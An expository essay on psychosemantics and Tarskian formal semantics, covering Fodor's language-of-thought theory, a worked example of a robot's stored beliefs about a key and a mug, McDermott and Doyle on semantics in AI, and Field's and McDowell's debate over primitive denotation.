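# Psychosemantics and formal semantics: what a model-theoretic interpretation shows about an agent's beliefs

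## What it means for an agent to have representations and beliefs

Psychosemantics is the part of the philosophy of mind that tries to explain why an agent's internal states mean what they do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word as the title of a 1987 book. Formal semantics is a different subject that grew out of logic. It derives the conditions under which a sentence is true from the meanings of the sentence's parts.

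Psychosemantics and formal semantics both bear on the question of how to find out what an agent believes. Suppose someone examines the inside of an agent (a person, an animal or a machine), finds states that behave like symbols, and assigns an object or a property to each of them, so that strings of these symbols come out true or false. The assignment alone does not tell that person what the agent believes, and seeing what is missing requires some vocabulary.

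### One everyday belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives an example in which two mental states explain why Mary walks to the refrigerator. She believes that there is orange juice in it, and she wants to drink some.

If Mary has this belief, then on most views she has a representation of the juice's being there, which is an internal state or symbol that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. If her brother finished the carton this morning, Mary's state still represents juice in the refrigerator, not an empty carton, so it is wrong. This is the sense of "representation" that matters for belief. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) warns in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers often use the word more loosely, for any internal pattern of activity, whether or not the pattern stands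 for anything.

The content of Mary's representation is what it represents to be the case, namely that there is orange juice in the refrigerator. Different states and symbols can share a content. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, points out that the belief that the sun is bright has the same content as the hope that it is, the English sentence "The sun is bright", and that sentence's French translation.

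A truth condition is how the world must be for a belief or sentence to be true. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gives the example of "Tom is Armenian", said of a man who is in fact Swiss. The truth condition is still Tom's being Armenian, and anyone who understands the sentence can know the truth condition without knowing Tom's nationality. Content and truth condition are closely related but perhaps not identical. According to Ryder, the standard view among naturalists is that truth conditions make up at least part of content. The qualification "at least part" allows for cases such as Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for the planet Venus. Someone can believe that Hesperus is Hesperus without believing that Hesperus is Phosphorus, though both beliefs are about the same planet.

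Belief is one of several propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something that can be true or false. Mary could have other attitudes to the same content. She could want there to be juice in the refrigerator, suppose that there is while she plans breakfast, or give it a probability of one in four. These attitudes affect her behaviour differently. If she is thirsty and believes there is juice in the refrigerator, she goes to the refrigerator. If she wants there to be juice in it but thinks it is empty, she may go to the shop. She can also keep the belief while she is asleep and not thinking about juice, so philosophers distinguish standing beliefs from the judgements a person is making at a given moment.

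Chalmers wants the study of AI systems to provide more than a list of active concepts, partly because a system can take different attitudes to the same proposition. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition could be the system's goal, its belief, or a passing supposition.

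### What a symbol stands for, and what makes it stand for that

A semantics for arithmetic includes the fact that "+" means addition. The sign has this meaning because a community of people uses it in a certain way, and philosophers of language call the study of such explanations metasemantics. Chalmers applies the same distinction to the brain. A certain type of neuron in the visual system represents edges, and causal connections between the neuron and edges in the world might explain why.

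Chalmers uses "psychosemantics" for both inquiries, but notes that most people follow Fodor and use the word only for the explanatory one. This report uses the narrower sense, in which a psychosemantics is a theory of what gives an agent's internal states their content.

An account of what something represents can be complete and correct without explaining why it represents that. For example, a table that pairs "+" with addition and "×" with multiplication is accurate. If people had adopted the two signs the other way around, a different table would be accurate, but neither table would explain why it was accurate.

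The two examples also differ in a way that makes the neuron the harder case. The explanation for "+" appeals to people who already have thoughts and intentions. Thermometers are similar: we read the height of the alcohol as a temperature, so our own mental states help to settle what the column represents. Ryder notes that this move threatens an infinite regress when applied to mental states themselves. If Mary's representation meant what it does only because some interpreter read it that way, the interpreter's reading would need a meaning too, and so on. Some representations, it seems, must have their content without anybody's help. (Not everyone accepts this. A family of views known as interpretivism ties what an agent believes to the best interpretation of it.)

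In practice, nobody can study what an unfamiliar system represents without assuming something about why its states have the content they do. A scientist may record what makes a neuron fire, treating a state's causes as a guide to its content. Another may alter the neuron's activity and watch what changes downstream, treating the state's use as the guide. Chalmers similarly divides much of the existing theory into principles of information and principles of use, and reports a widespread belief that neither kind is enough alone.

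### The representational theory of mind

The best-known version of Fodor's representational theory of mind holds that thinking takes place in an internal language, Mentalese. Words in Mentalese combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they combine.

On this theory Mary's belief is a relation between her and a Mentalese sentence, and the sentence has a content. Write B(X, S) for "thinker X stands in the belief relation to Mentalese sentence S", and M(S, p) for "S means that p". Then:

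X believes that p if and only if, for some S, B(X, S) and M(S, p).

Desire is analyzed the same way, but with a different relation between the agent and the sentence. If Mary wanted there to be juice, she would stand in the desire relation to the same sentence S, with the same meaning. Philosophers often speak of a "belief box" and a "desire box". These terms stand for functional roles, meaning patterns of causes and effects, rather than places in the brain.

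As the philosopher Hartry Field saw, the formula separates two questions about belief. An account of B would explain what makes Mary's state a belief rather than a wish, and an account of M would explain why it concerns orange juice. Psychosemantics is about M. A truth definition, which a formal semantics uses to compute the truth conditions of complex sentences, is also about M but covers only part of it.

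A second thesis of Fodor's is that thinking is a causal sequence of such sentences. Suppose Mary believes that if there is juice in the refrigerator, she need not go to the shop. When she comes to believe that there is juice, she concludes that she need not go. Alan Turing had shown that a machine can carry out inferences of this kind by reacting only to the form of the symbols, without ever moving from truths to a falsehood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains that much of the theory's appeal for Fodor was that it showed how a purely mechanical process could also be rational. But machinery that reacts only to form has no access to what the symbols stand for, and something besides their form has to determine that.

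Fodor's main argument that the internal medium is a language starts from the range of thoughts people can have. Anyone who can think that the book is to the left of the cup can also think that the cup is to the left of the book, and there seems to be no longest thought. A finite stock of words with rules for combining them would explain both facts.

However, the theory cannot be true of every belief we ascribe. You presumably believed that there are no elephants on Jupiter before you read this sentence, but your belief box contained no Mentalese sentence with that meaning. Daniel Dennett gave a related example, in which a programmer said of a rival's chess program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's play, although no symbol in the program meant anything like that.

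Fodor restricted the theory to core cases, in which the attitude occurs as an episode in a mental process and has effects there. A tacit belief about Jupiter has no such effects until the question comes up. The chess program represents positions on the board, and its tendency to move the queen early is a by-product of how it processes them. A system can follow a rule without containing a statement of it. This seems a fair reply, but it narrows the theory. Some useful everyday ascriptions of belief will correspond to no internal sentence, and an investigator who searches only for sentences will miss them.

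According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, present defenders of Mentalese tend to treat it as a working hypothesis with competitors, and many of them, like Fodor, allow that the mind also uses maps, images and other formats. The need for a psychosemantics does not depend on whether Mentalese exists. Fodor insisted that anyone who believes in propositional attitudes must give an account of representation, including philosophers who reject sentences in the head.

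### Fodor's conditions on belief

Which internal states would deserve to be called beliefs? Fodor's answer in *Psychosemantics* was a stipulation, which Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a long critical review of the book, quote and discuss. A psychology endorses the propositional attitudes, he proposed, if it postulates states that meet the following conditions:

1. They are semantically evaluable. Mary's belief is true or false, depending on what is in the refrigerator.
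2. They have causal powers. The belief, together with her thirst, makes her walk.
3. The implicit generalisations of common-sense psychology are largely true of them. People who want something and believe they can get it by a certain action tend, other things being equal, to take that action.

On Fodor's account, vindicating common-sense psychology means showing that a respectable science could recognise states like these. Jones and colleagues ask why science should decide the matter, since no respectable science recognises comfortable chairs or legally binding sales, and nobody concludes that there are none. They answer on Fodor's behalf that beliefs belong to a theory of what causes behaviour. If no science recognises such states, the explanations that cite them are false, and without those explanations there is little reason to insist that the states exist. Jones and colleagues accept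 the list for the sake of argument, though they are unsure whether they have any intuitions about the essential properties of beliefs.

The first two conditions are hard to satisfy together. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different compound that looks and behaves like water. You have a double there, identical to you atom for atom. When you both say "Water is wet", your belief is true if H₂O is wet, and your double's is true if XYZ is wet. So truth conditions depend partly on an agent's surroundings, while a state's power to move the agent's limbs seems to depend on what is inside the agent. In response, Fodor proposed in 1987 that you and your double share "narrow content", a function that takes a context, such as Earth or Twin Earth, and returns a truth condition. Jones and colleagues suspected that states sorted by narrow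 content would fail the first condition, since such a function is not true or false without a context. By the mid-1990s Fodor had adopted a theory on which content lies wholly in relations to the world.

The third condition is the most flexible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor did not think a mature psychology had to keep the everyday categories of belief and desire, and he once suggested that our ways of telling beliefs apart might be too vague for science. But he insisted that psychology include states that both have content and cause things.

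### The demand for a naturalistic theory

A state that has content and also causes things has to fit somewhere into the physical world, and Fodor thought that philosophers owed an explanation of how. Fodor put the minimum requirement as a schema:

"R represents S" is true if and only if C.

Here R is a representation, S is a state of affairs, such as the juice being in the refrigerator, and C is a condition that the theorist has to supply. C may not contain semantic terms, such as "means", "refers" or "true", or intentional ones, such as "believes" or "intends". Without this restriction the task would be trivial. "R represents S if and only if Mary uses R to think about S" might well be correct, but it explains what R is about in terms of what Mary's thought is about.

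The demand is weaker than it may sound. Fodor had argued since 1974 that psychology does not reduce to physics, and the schema does not require C to be written in the language of physics. C could refer to causes, laws or biological functions. Meeting the demand also does not make a theory right. Resemblance seems to be a natural relation, and some philosophers have tried to build representation out of it. Unlike representation, though, resemblance is symmetric. The concept *this tiger* also represents only one tiger, however many others look just like it.

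Fodor thought that psychology needs such a theory because it explains what people do by citing beliefs and other states with content. The standing worry about these explanations was that the physical facts might not settle what represents what, which would leave content with no place in the natural order. W. V. Quine had already drawn the sceptical conclusion and written of the emptiness of a science of intention. If Quine was right, the explanation of Mary's walk would cite a property that the sciences could not recognise, as would nearly everything we say about why people act. Fodor thought the collapse of common-sense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". A condition C would remove the ground for the worry about content.

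Tyler Burge, who believes in mental representation as firmly as Fodor did, calls the existing naturalistic proposals hopeless and denies that representation needs to be reduced to anything else. He thinks it is enough to trace its connections with causal, biological and other phenomena. The history of these proposals gives him some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even the best-developed ones face problems that no one knows how to solve, and that new proposals became less frequent in the 2000s. Still, the failure to find a reduction does not show that there is none, and anyone who drops the demand for one needs another way to defend the claim that a state means one thing and not another.

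In 1984 Fodor knew of only two kinds of naturalistic theory of representation, one based on resemblance and the other on causation. He rejected the first outright. He thought the second was the best hope available, despite its trouble with false beliefs. It led him to a proposal he called asymmetric dependence, on which a symbol's mistaken causes depend on its correct causes and not the other way round.

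## How a model-theoretic interpretation assigns truth conditions

Even if Fodor's proposal, or some other psychosemantics, settled what each word of an agent's inner language stands for, we would still need to work out when whole sentences are true. The logician Alfred Tarski showed how to do that in the 1930s. Given what the names refer to and what the predicates apply to, his method yields a truth condition for every sentence that can be built from them. It became the standard semantics for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". In the 1970s, some AI researchers began to argue that their field needed it because nobody could tell what the data structures in many AI programs meant.

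### Domains and interpretations

A first-order language has logical symbols, whose meaning is fixed, and non-logical symbols, whose meaning is not. The logical symbols include ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∀ (for all) and the variables x1, x2 and so on. The non-logical symbols that matter here are names and predicates. Ernest Davis's textbook chapter *Logic* gives the usual way of supplying their meanings:

- A domain D is a set of individuals, which can be anything: people, numbers, kitchenware.
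- An interpretation I assigns an individual in D to each name, and a set of k-tuples of individuals in D to each predicate with k places.

A structure is a domain together with relations on it. The ordinary interpretation of "married" assigns the predicate the set of all married pairs, including ⟨Douglas Fairbanks, Mary Pickford⟩ and ⟨Mary Pickford, Douglas Fairbanks⟩. A relation in this sense is just a list of the things that stand in it. If all married couples, and no other pairs of people, shared a bank account, "married" and "shares a bank account with" would be assigned the same set.

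An interpretation does not have to be sensible. Davis mentions one in which "mary" names the pharaoh Thutmose III, "john" names Lizzie Borden, and "married" relates shoe salesmen to their customers.

### The recursive clauses

Given an interpretation, the truth conditions of simple sentences are easy to state. "married(john, mary)" is true if the pair of individuals named is in the set for "married", and otherwise false. Sentences with "not" and "and" are only slightly harder, but "all" is a problem because it can apply to a part that has no truth value of its own. For example, ∀x1 ¬In(x1, n3), which means that nothing is in n3, contains In(x1, n3), which is neither true nor false because x1 doesn't name anything.

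Tarski's solution was to treat variables as temporary names. Take an infinite sequence s = (s1, s2, …) of objects from the domain and let x1 stand for s1, x2 for s2, and so on. A name such as n3 denotes whatever the interpretation assigns to it, regardless of s. One can then define what it is for a formula to be true relative to s, or, in the usual terminology, for s to satisfy the formula. The clauses below follow the version that Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, gave, with a domain added and with room for predicates of several places:

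1. s satisfies P(t1, …, tk) if and only if the k-tuple of objects that t1, …, tk denote relative to s belongs to I(P).
2. s satisfies ¬A if and only if s does not satisfy A.
3. s satisfies A ∧ B if and only if s satisfies A and s satisfies B.
4. s satisfies ∀xk A if and only if A is satisfied by every sequence of objects from D that differs from s in the kth place at most.

If a sentence has no free variables, the choice of sequence s does not affect whether s satisfies it. So a sentence is true in a structure, under a given interpretation, if and only if every sequence satisfies it.

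The definition is recursive. Each of clauses 2 to 4 reduces a formula to shorter ones, until only clause 1 applies. Other logical words need no separate clauses, because "if A then B" can abbreviate ¬(A ∧ ¬B), and "for some x, A" can abbreviate ¬∀x ¬A.

Davis points out that these clauses impose real constraints, while conceding that they may seem merely to translate "¬" as "not" and "∧" as "and". For example, the truth value of ¬A depends only on the truth value of A. "If A then B" is true whenever A is false, whether or not A has anything to do with B.

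### A robot, a key and a mug

Consider a household robot that stores four sentences:

In(n1, n3)
In(n2, n4)
¬In(n1, n4)
¬In(n2, n3)

Its designer intends n1 to name a certain key, n2 a mug, n3 a chest and n4 a drawer, and "In" to stand for being inside. The key is in the chest and the mug is in the drawer. So the domain is {key, mug, chest, drawer}, and I(In) = {⟨key, chest⟩, ⟨mug, drawer⟩}.

By clause 1, In(n1, n3) is true, because n1 denotes the key, n3 denotes the chest, and ⟨key, chest⟩ is in the set. In(n2, n4) is true for the same reason. The pair ⟨key, drawer⟩ is not in the set, so In(n1, n4) is false, and by clause 2 its negation is true. ¬In(n2, n3) is also true, because ⟨mug, chest⟩ is not in the set, so all four of the robot's sentences are true.

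Someone then moves the key to the drawer while the robot is switched off. The names denote the same things as before, and "In" still stands for being inside, but the set of pairs is now {⟨key, drawer⟩, ⟨mug, drawer⟩}.

| Stored sentence | Truth condition | Key in chest | Key in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In(n1, n3) | The key is in the chest | True | False |
| In(n2, n4) | The mug is in the drawer | True | True |
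| ¬In(n1, n4) | The key is not in the drawer | True | False |
| ¬In(n2, n3) | The mug is not in the chest | True | True |

Both sentences about the key have become false, though nothing inside the robot has changed. The calculation also shows exactly which entries need correcting.

The last two columns of the table contain truth values, each of which comes from a single set of pairs. Knowing the truth condition in the second column requires knowing which set of pairs would go with any given arrangement of the objects. No single list of pairs contains this information, which comes from the designer's decision that "In" stands for being inside.

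The sentence ∀x1 ¬In(x1, n3), "the chest is empty", illustrates clause 4. In the original arrangement, a sequence that begins with the key satisfies In(x1, n3), so it does not satisfy the negation, and the universal sentence is false. After the move, whichever of the four objects we put in first place, its pair with the chest is not in the set, so the sentence is true.

But suppose there is a spoon in the chest, and the robot has no name for it. Then ¬In(n1, n3), ¬In(n2, n3), ¬In(n3, n3) and ¬In(n4, n3) are all true, yet the chest is not empty. A sequence that begins with the spoon is a counterexample to the claim that the chest is empty, which is why clause 4 is about objects rather than the names in a language.

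The AI researcher Pat Hayes (2001), writing on a mailing list about logic for the web, observed that some people take "not p" to mean that p is false, others that nobody has proved p, and others that they are making no claim about p. If the robot's sentence ¬In(n1, n4) meant only that the robot could not prove that the key was in the drawer, it would still be true after the key had moved, whereas under clause 2 it is false. Hayes compared a definition like clause 2 to the standard metre in Paris, which nobody uses for everyday measuring but which settles disputes about lengths.

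### Consistency, entailment and proof

The discussion so far has covered one intended interpretation, but entailment is defined using all interpretations. A set of sentences Γ entails a sentence A, written Γ ⊨ A, if and only if A is true under every interpretation, over any domain, that makes all the sentences in Γ true.

The robot's four sentences entail that something is in n3. If we add an identity sign to the language, they also entail that n1 and n2 are different things. This is because the robot stores both In(n1, n3) and ¬In(n2, n3), which could not both be true if n1 and n2 denoted the same object.

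However, the four sentences do not entail ¬In(n3, n1), that the chest is not in the key. If "In" meant "is married to" and the names picked out two couples, all four could be true and In(n3, n1) would be true too. Anyone who knows what a chest is will find it obvious that it does not fit into a key, but this knowledge is not among the things the robot stores. The designer could supply it with an axiom:

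∀x1 ∀x2 ¬(In(x1, x2) ∧ In(x2, x1))

The axiom is false if "In" means "is married to", so adding it excludes that interpretation, and ¬In(n3, n1) now follows. Axioms get their meaning this way in the approach Hayes championed in the 1970s. *Admissible State Semantics for Representational Systems* (Doyle 1983) describes the approach as translating each of a system's representations into sentences of logic and finding their meaning by looking at the structures in which those sentences are true. Each further axiom rules out some of these structures.

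Interpretations can also show that a set of sentences is consistent, meaning that one cannot prove both a sentence and its negation from it. One interpretation that makes every sentence in the set true is enough, provided that the rules of proof never lead from truths to a falsehood. Checking the possible proofs one at a time could never show consistency, because there are infinitely many. The original arrangement of key and mug is an interpretation that makes the robot's four sentences true, so they are consistent.

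The stored sentences are still consistent after the key has moved, although two of them are then false, so consistency is a weak check on whether a robot has things right. Suppose the robot looks into the drawer, sees the key and stores In(n1, n4). Its store now contains both this sentence and its negation. Deleting the new entry would remove the contradiction but leave the robot as wrong as before. Deleting ¬In(n1, n4) instead would also restore consistency, but the store would still include the false In(n1, n3). Finding that error requires knowing which objects n1 and n3 denote and where those objects are.

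A computer applies rules of inference to the forms of sentences, without surveying interpretations, and we can use the semantics to judge those rules. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule for inferring B from A and "if A then B". Suppose both premises are true. "If A then B" abbreviates ¬(A ∧ ¬B), so by clause 2 the conjunction A ∧ ¬B is not true. Since A is true, clause 3 implies that ¬B is not true, so B is true. This argument doesn't depend on what A and B are about, so the rule preserves truth under every interpretation.

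Write Γ ⊢ A for "there is a proof of A from Γ". A logic is sound if Γ ⊨ A whenever Γ ⊢ A, which means that its proofs never lead from truths to a falsehood. It is complete if Γ ⊢ A whenever Γ ⊨ A, so that there is a proof of everything that follows. First-order logic has both properties, and Kurt Gödel proved the second. (His more famous incompleteness theorem concerns sets of axioms. A set of axioms is complete if, for each sentence in the language, one can prove either it or its negation, and Gödel showed that the standard axioms of arithmetic are not. Neither are the robot's four sentences, which leave it open whether the chest is in the key.)

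Soundness explains how Turing's machines can preserve truth while reacting only to form. According to Hayes, the person who writes a rule can check once that it preserves truth in every interpretation. The machine can then apply the rule to any subject matter without using the semantics.

### McDermott's case for semantics in AI

Drew McDermott thought that much of the AI of his day badly needed checks of this kind. In *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!* (1978), he used PTRANS, a symbol for physical movement, as his example. He stipulated that a PTRANS sentence is true if an agent x has ever transferred an object y from a place u to a place v, and that "y IS at v" is true if y has at some time been at v.

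He then considered two rules. The first lets one infer that y IS at v from x PTRANSed y from u to v. This rule is sound, because anything that someone has transferred to a place has been there at some time.

The other rule was meant to capture the idea that nothing moves unless somebody moves it. If y IS at v1, v1 is not the same place as v, and no x has PTRANSed y to v, then one may infer that it is not the case that y IS at v. The rule is false, because "Not (y IS at v)" is true only if y has never been at v and never will be. If an object has been in one place and nobody ever took it to another, it doesn't follow that it has never been in the other. For example, a key that a locksmith cut in a workshop and then carried to a house has been in both places, though nobody ever took it to the workshop.

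A notation without times cannot express that nothing moves by itself, at least not in the obvious way. McDermott took this as a strong argument for adding symbols for particular times and events. The robot's notation has a related fault, because In(n1, n3) becomes false when the key moves. A three-place sentence, "the key is in the chest at noon on Monday", would stay true, and the robot could add a sentence about Tuesday without contradicting it.

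McDermott admitted that spelling out what PTRANS denotes can seem to just repeat the obvious, but he thought it was useful because it commits the designer to a meaning. Other people can judge whether a rule containing a symbol is true only once the designer has said exactly what the symbol denotes. In a system called AMORD, programmers used the symbol SHOW to direct the search for proofs, and "SHOW p" seemed to mean that the system was currently interested in whether p was true. McDermott imagined an insurance company that adds a rule to cancel John Doe's policy if anyone is interested in John Doe's health. Somebody then enters a SHOW expression with a variable in it, to ask whose health is bad. The expression matches the rule and John Doe loses his policy, which McDermott called both unfair and unsound.

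He expected colleagues to reply that the only test of a program is whether it works. He answered that people also need to understand it, because no practical program is ever finished, and those who extend it want to add correct new rules without breaking the old ones.

Another objection is that people do not carry a Tarskian semantics in their heads, so it should not interest anyone who studies how people or robots think. McDermott accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. He replied that no one had proposed to put the semantics in the robot's head, and that it "is for our use, as a tool in analyzing knowledge representations." An analyst can therefore pair n1 with the key when describing the robot, even if the robot never consults that pairing. This seems right, but it limits what the pairing can show. An analyst who calculates that In(n1, n3) is false has not yet shown that the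 robot is mistaken about a key, because that also depends on whether the pairing is right for this robot.

McDermott acknowledged two gaps in the method. First, adding an axiom to a standard logic never invalidates an earlier inference, but sensible people stop planning to drive when they learn that someone has stolen their tires. Second, the clauses above determine whether a compound formula is true from what its parts denote and whether those parts are true, but whether Mary believes that John is fat does not depend on whether John is fat. Sentences about belief therefore need a richer semantics, in which formulas denote something more abstract than truth values. For the robot, the clauses give a truth condition to In(n1, n3) but not to "The robot believes that the key is in the chest".

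Nine years later McDermott (1987) attacked the logicist school in AI, to which he had belonged. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with him, and described the logicist view as the claim that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. Someone can reject that view and still use Tarski's clauses as an analyst's tool, because the clauses have no implications for how an agent reasons.

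### Internal and external meanings

Hayes's approach was to translate everything into logic. But many of the representations in AI programs are about the program itself, and in Doyle's experience their translations became too complicated for designers or users to follow. To address this, he distinguished two kinds of meaning. A representation has an external meaning if it refers to things outside the agent, such as diseases or geological formations, and an internal meaning if it concerns the agent's own components.

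Doyle defined a component's internal meaning as the set of the agent's states in which that component may properly occur. Each state is a subset of E, the set of all components that could ever occur in the agent. If a component d must always occur with the components in A, its internal meaning is the set of states that include all of A. If d must never occur with any of them, its internal meaning is the set of states that contain none of them. If d is purely about the outside world, its internal meaning is the set of all states. A state is admissible only if it belongs to the internal meaning of every component in it.

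Suppose our robot has an extra component, e, which requires that the store never contain both In(n1, n3) and In(n1, n4). A state with e and both sentences is then inadmissible, and the robot can fix this by deleting one of the sentences. A programmer can check whether it does so without knowing what n1 names. But the truth of In(n1, n3) depends on where the key is, which the robot cannot change by editing its memory. If someone moves the key to the drawer, the robot's state remains admissible even though two of its sentences are false.

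Doyle left external meanings to "the standard tools of model theory". Those tools start from an interpretation, which in AI normally comes from the designer. In *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth call this the intended interpretation and stress that the computer has no access to it, only to the sentences. If those sentences are true in the intended interpretation, so is everything they entail, because what they entail is true in every interpretation that makes them true. If the designer has included a false sentence, the sentences it entails may be false too. Poole and Mackworth limit their claim that the computer does not know what its symbols mean to computers that cannot perceive or act.

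In AI, Robert Kowalski's *Logic without Model Theory* proposed to define truth without an interpretation, as a relation between the sentences an agent stores and the sentences that record its observations. This is attractive because the agent has both. But the robot was switched off when someone moved the key, so it made no observation that conflicts with In(n1, n3). On Tarski's account, the sentence became false as soon as the key left the chest. We ordinarily judge beliefs this way too, since we would say that Mary was wrong about the juice even before she opened the refrigerator.

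Galton (1988), in *Formal Semantics*, distinguished what an expression means in a language from what a person means by using it. He thought Tarski's method suited artificial languages, but denied that this made it relevant to the problem of meaning in AI. The robot's designer has stipulated what n1 means, and the clauses then give the truth conditions of sentences containing it. Field found that Tarski's theory explains truth in terms of what names denote and what predicates apply to, but does not explain those relations. This gap becomes a practical problem for an agent whose symbols nobody designed, because no stipulation fixes what they mean.

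## What a truth definition leaves unexplained

In the early 1930s many scientifically minded philosophers distrusted words such as "true" and "denotes" because they could not see how a scientific description of the world could include them. Tarski's work reassured them, and Karl Popper wrote that he no longer hesitated to speak of truth and falsity. In 1972 Field argued that much of this reassurance was mistaken. Tarski left denotation unexplained, so anyone who still distrusts "denotes" has as much reason as before to distrust "true".

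### Two versions of the theory

Field compared the theory he thought Tarski should have given, which he called T1, with the one Tarski did give, T2. The two theories treat "not", "and" and "all" in the same way. They differ over names, predicates and function symbols such as "father of". Applied to one of the robot's sentences, they yield:

- T1: In(n1, n3) is true if and only if "In" applies to the pair consisting of what n1 denotes and what n3 denotes.
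- T2: In(n1, n3) is true if and only if the key is in the chest.

T1 contains the semantic words "applies to" and "denotes". Field introduced the term "primitive denotation" for the relation between a simple expression and what it names or applies to, so T1 explains truth in terms of primitive denotation. He thought this was an important achievement. This explanation is also all a logician needs to ask whether some choice of denotations would make a given set of sentences true.

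Tarski wanted more. He had resolved not to use any semantic concept that he could not first reduce to other concepts, and he kept to this by translating. Someone who writes a theory of German in English can replace "what 'Deutschland' denotes" with "Germany". Once every simple expression has a translation, the semantic words disappear. Denotation itself then gets a definition of this form:

N denotes a if and only if N is "Deutschland" and a is Germany, or N is "Frankreich" and a is France, and so on for every other name.

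The translations have to be right. A theory that translated "Deutschland" as "Bertrand Russell" would be false. Field's standard was that a translation must denote the same thing as the original and must contain no semantic words. "Denotes the same thing" is itself a semantic notion, but Field did not count this as an objection, because the notion guides the person who writes the theory and does not appear in the theory. It does matter to an investigator who finds the robot without its documentation, because she would have to know what n1 denotes before she could write the list and so could not use the list to find out.

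Field thought Tarski's motive was physicalism, the doctrine that physical facts explain all chemical, biological, psychological and semantic facts. Suppose a woman has two sons, only one of whom has haemophilia. Genetics traces the difference to a gene that was in only one of the ova. A physicalist expects to find a physical difference between the ova, and will not settle for the statement that one of them had a haemophilia gene. If "true" and "denotes" had no physical explanation, a physicalist would have to stop using them. T2 seemed to remove the problem, since it defines truth without semantic words.

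### Defining valence by a list

Field's reply was a comparison with chemistry. The valence of an element is an integer that represents how the element combines with others. A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have defined it like this:

An element has valence n if and only if it is sulphur and n = −2, or it is potassium and n = +1, and so on.

A definition that lists the valence of every element gets every case right without using the word "valence" on its right-hand side. But it does not explain why potassium has the valence it has, and it gives no reason to think that valence depends on anything physical. Scientists supplied that explanation early in the twentieth century, when they found the structural properties of atoms that determine valence. If all such attempts had failed, they would eventually have had to give up either valence or physicalism, even if they had written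 out the list. Field remarked that one could use the same method to reconcile witchcraft with physics by listing every witch with her victims, as long as witches cast only finitely many spells.

Field accepted that T2 is more than a list, because it also has clauses for complex sentences, and he extended the comparison with valence to cover them. Chemists also assign valences to groups of atoms, which they could work out from the valences of the elements and the way the atoms fit together. Rules for doing this would be informative, and they correspond to T1. Adding the list of the elements' valences to the rules would not make them any more of a reduction. Similarly, Tarski's whole semantic theory is logically equivalent to T1 plus three lists, one each for names, predicates and function symbols. Field concluded that everything of theoretical interest in it was already in T1.

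The lists also have practical limits. If German speakers coin a new name, someone has to add a clause to T2, whereas T1 already covers the name. A list of what German names denote doesn't help us understand the claim that "glub" denotes different things in different languages, or work out what would have been the case if people had used "Germany" for France. T1 also handles ambiguity better. One person may use "John takes grass" to mean that John Smith smokes marijuana, and another to mean that John Jones steals lawn material. T1 applies to each utterance separately, and a theory of primitive denotation has to explain why the same words denote different things.

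The same kind of question arises for the robot. Suppose a technician copies its memory into a second robot, which works in a different house with a different key. Does n1 in the second robot denote the first key, the second key or nothing at all? The list that pairs n1 with the first key is correct for the first robot, but it doesn't determine what n1 denotes in the second. An explanation of why n1 denotes the first key in the first robot might determine that.

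### What a theory of primitive denotation would do

An explanation of reference would specify, without using semantic words, what makes a name denote a particular thing and what makes a predicate apply to some things and not others. When Tarski was writing, the only theory available was Bertrand Russell's. On Russell's view, "Cicero" denotes Cicero because speakers link the name to a description such as "the denouncer of Catiline". But the words in the description also refer to things. To avoid a circle, Russell ranked words from less to more basic, and held that the most basic ones attach to things we are directly acquainted with. Field found this very implausible. Among other problems, the rules of language would guarantee that Cicero, if he existed, denounced Catiline, whatever historians discovered. Field conjectured that philosophers had settled for Tarski's lists of what each word refers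 to because Russell's theory was the only alternative.

By 1972 another candidate was the causal theory of Saul Kripke and others, which traces a name back through its users to its bearer. Field did not think that anyone could develop a purely causal theory. He claimed only that some theory of roughly this kind had to be possible if physicalists were to keep using the word "denotes". He also did not insist on a perfect reduction, since chemists are right to keep the concept of valence even though it reduces to physics only approximately. But requiring an approximate reduction is still a substantial demand, because "is a reincarnation of" does not reduce to respectable biology even approximately.

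Field's 1972 argument was about public languages, and his 1978 paper "Mental Representation" extended it to thought. If beliefs involve internal sentences, we can use Tarski's clauses to derive each sentence's truth condition from what its simple parts denote, but we need a separate theory to explain why those parts denote what they do.

That theory would be a psychosemantics for the words of Mentalese. Unlike a theory of public names, it cannot appeal to what a name's users intend to refer to, because on Fodor's view having such an intention already involves an internal sentence with content.

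### Starting from whole sentences

Field's demand assumes that the explanation of meaning goes from words to sentences, as the derivation of truth conditions does. John McDowell denied this in his reply, *Physicalism and primitive denotation* (1978). In a theory of German, the truth condition of "Schnee ist weiss" follows from axioms about "Schnee" and "weiss". McDowell argued that those axioms are acceptable because the truth conditions they yield for whole sentences help us make sense of German speakers as people with beliefs and purposes. On his view, we test an axiom about what a name denotes by checking the truth conditions of sentences that contain the name against speakers' behaviour and surroundings, so the axiom needs no separate support from a causal theory. McDowell also thought that a physicalist could accept this, because everything that happens can be physical even if concepts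 such as belief do not reduce to those of physics.

The history of valence suggests that this may not dispose of Field's demand. Chemists worked out the valences of elements from the compounds that the elements form, so their evidence also came from wholes, but something about the atoms still explained valence. Similarly, we learn what a name denotes by interpreting sentences, but something further may make it denote that thing. McDowell could answer that semantics need not resemble chemistry in this respect, and the comparison alone cannot prove that it does.

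A psychosemantics faces a more direct difficulty. McDowell's account relies on speakers' beliefs and desires to settle what their sentences mean. That is reasonable for a public language such as German. But if the sentences are internal, and having a belief consists partly in having such a sentence with a certain content, the account assumes what a psychosemantics is supposed to explain. One can avoid this by denying that beliefs get their content from internal sentences, but then one needs another explanation of belief.

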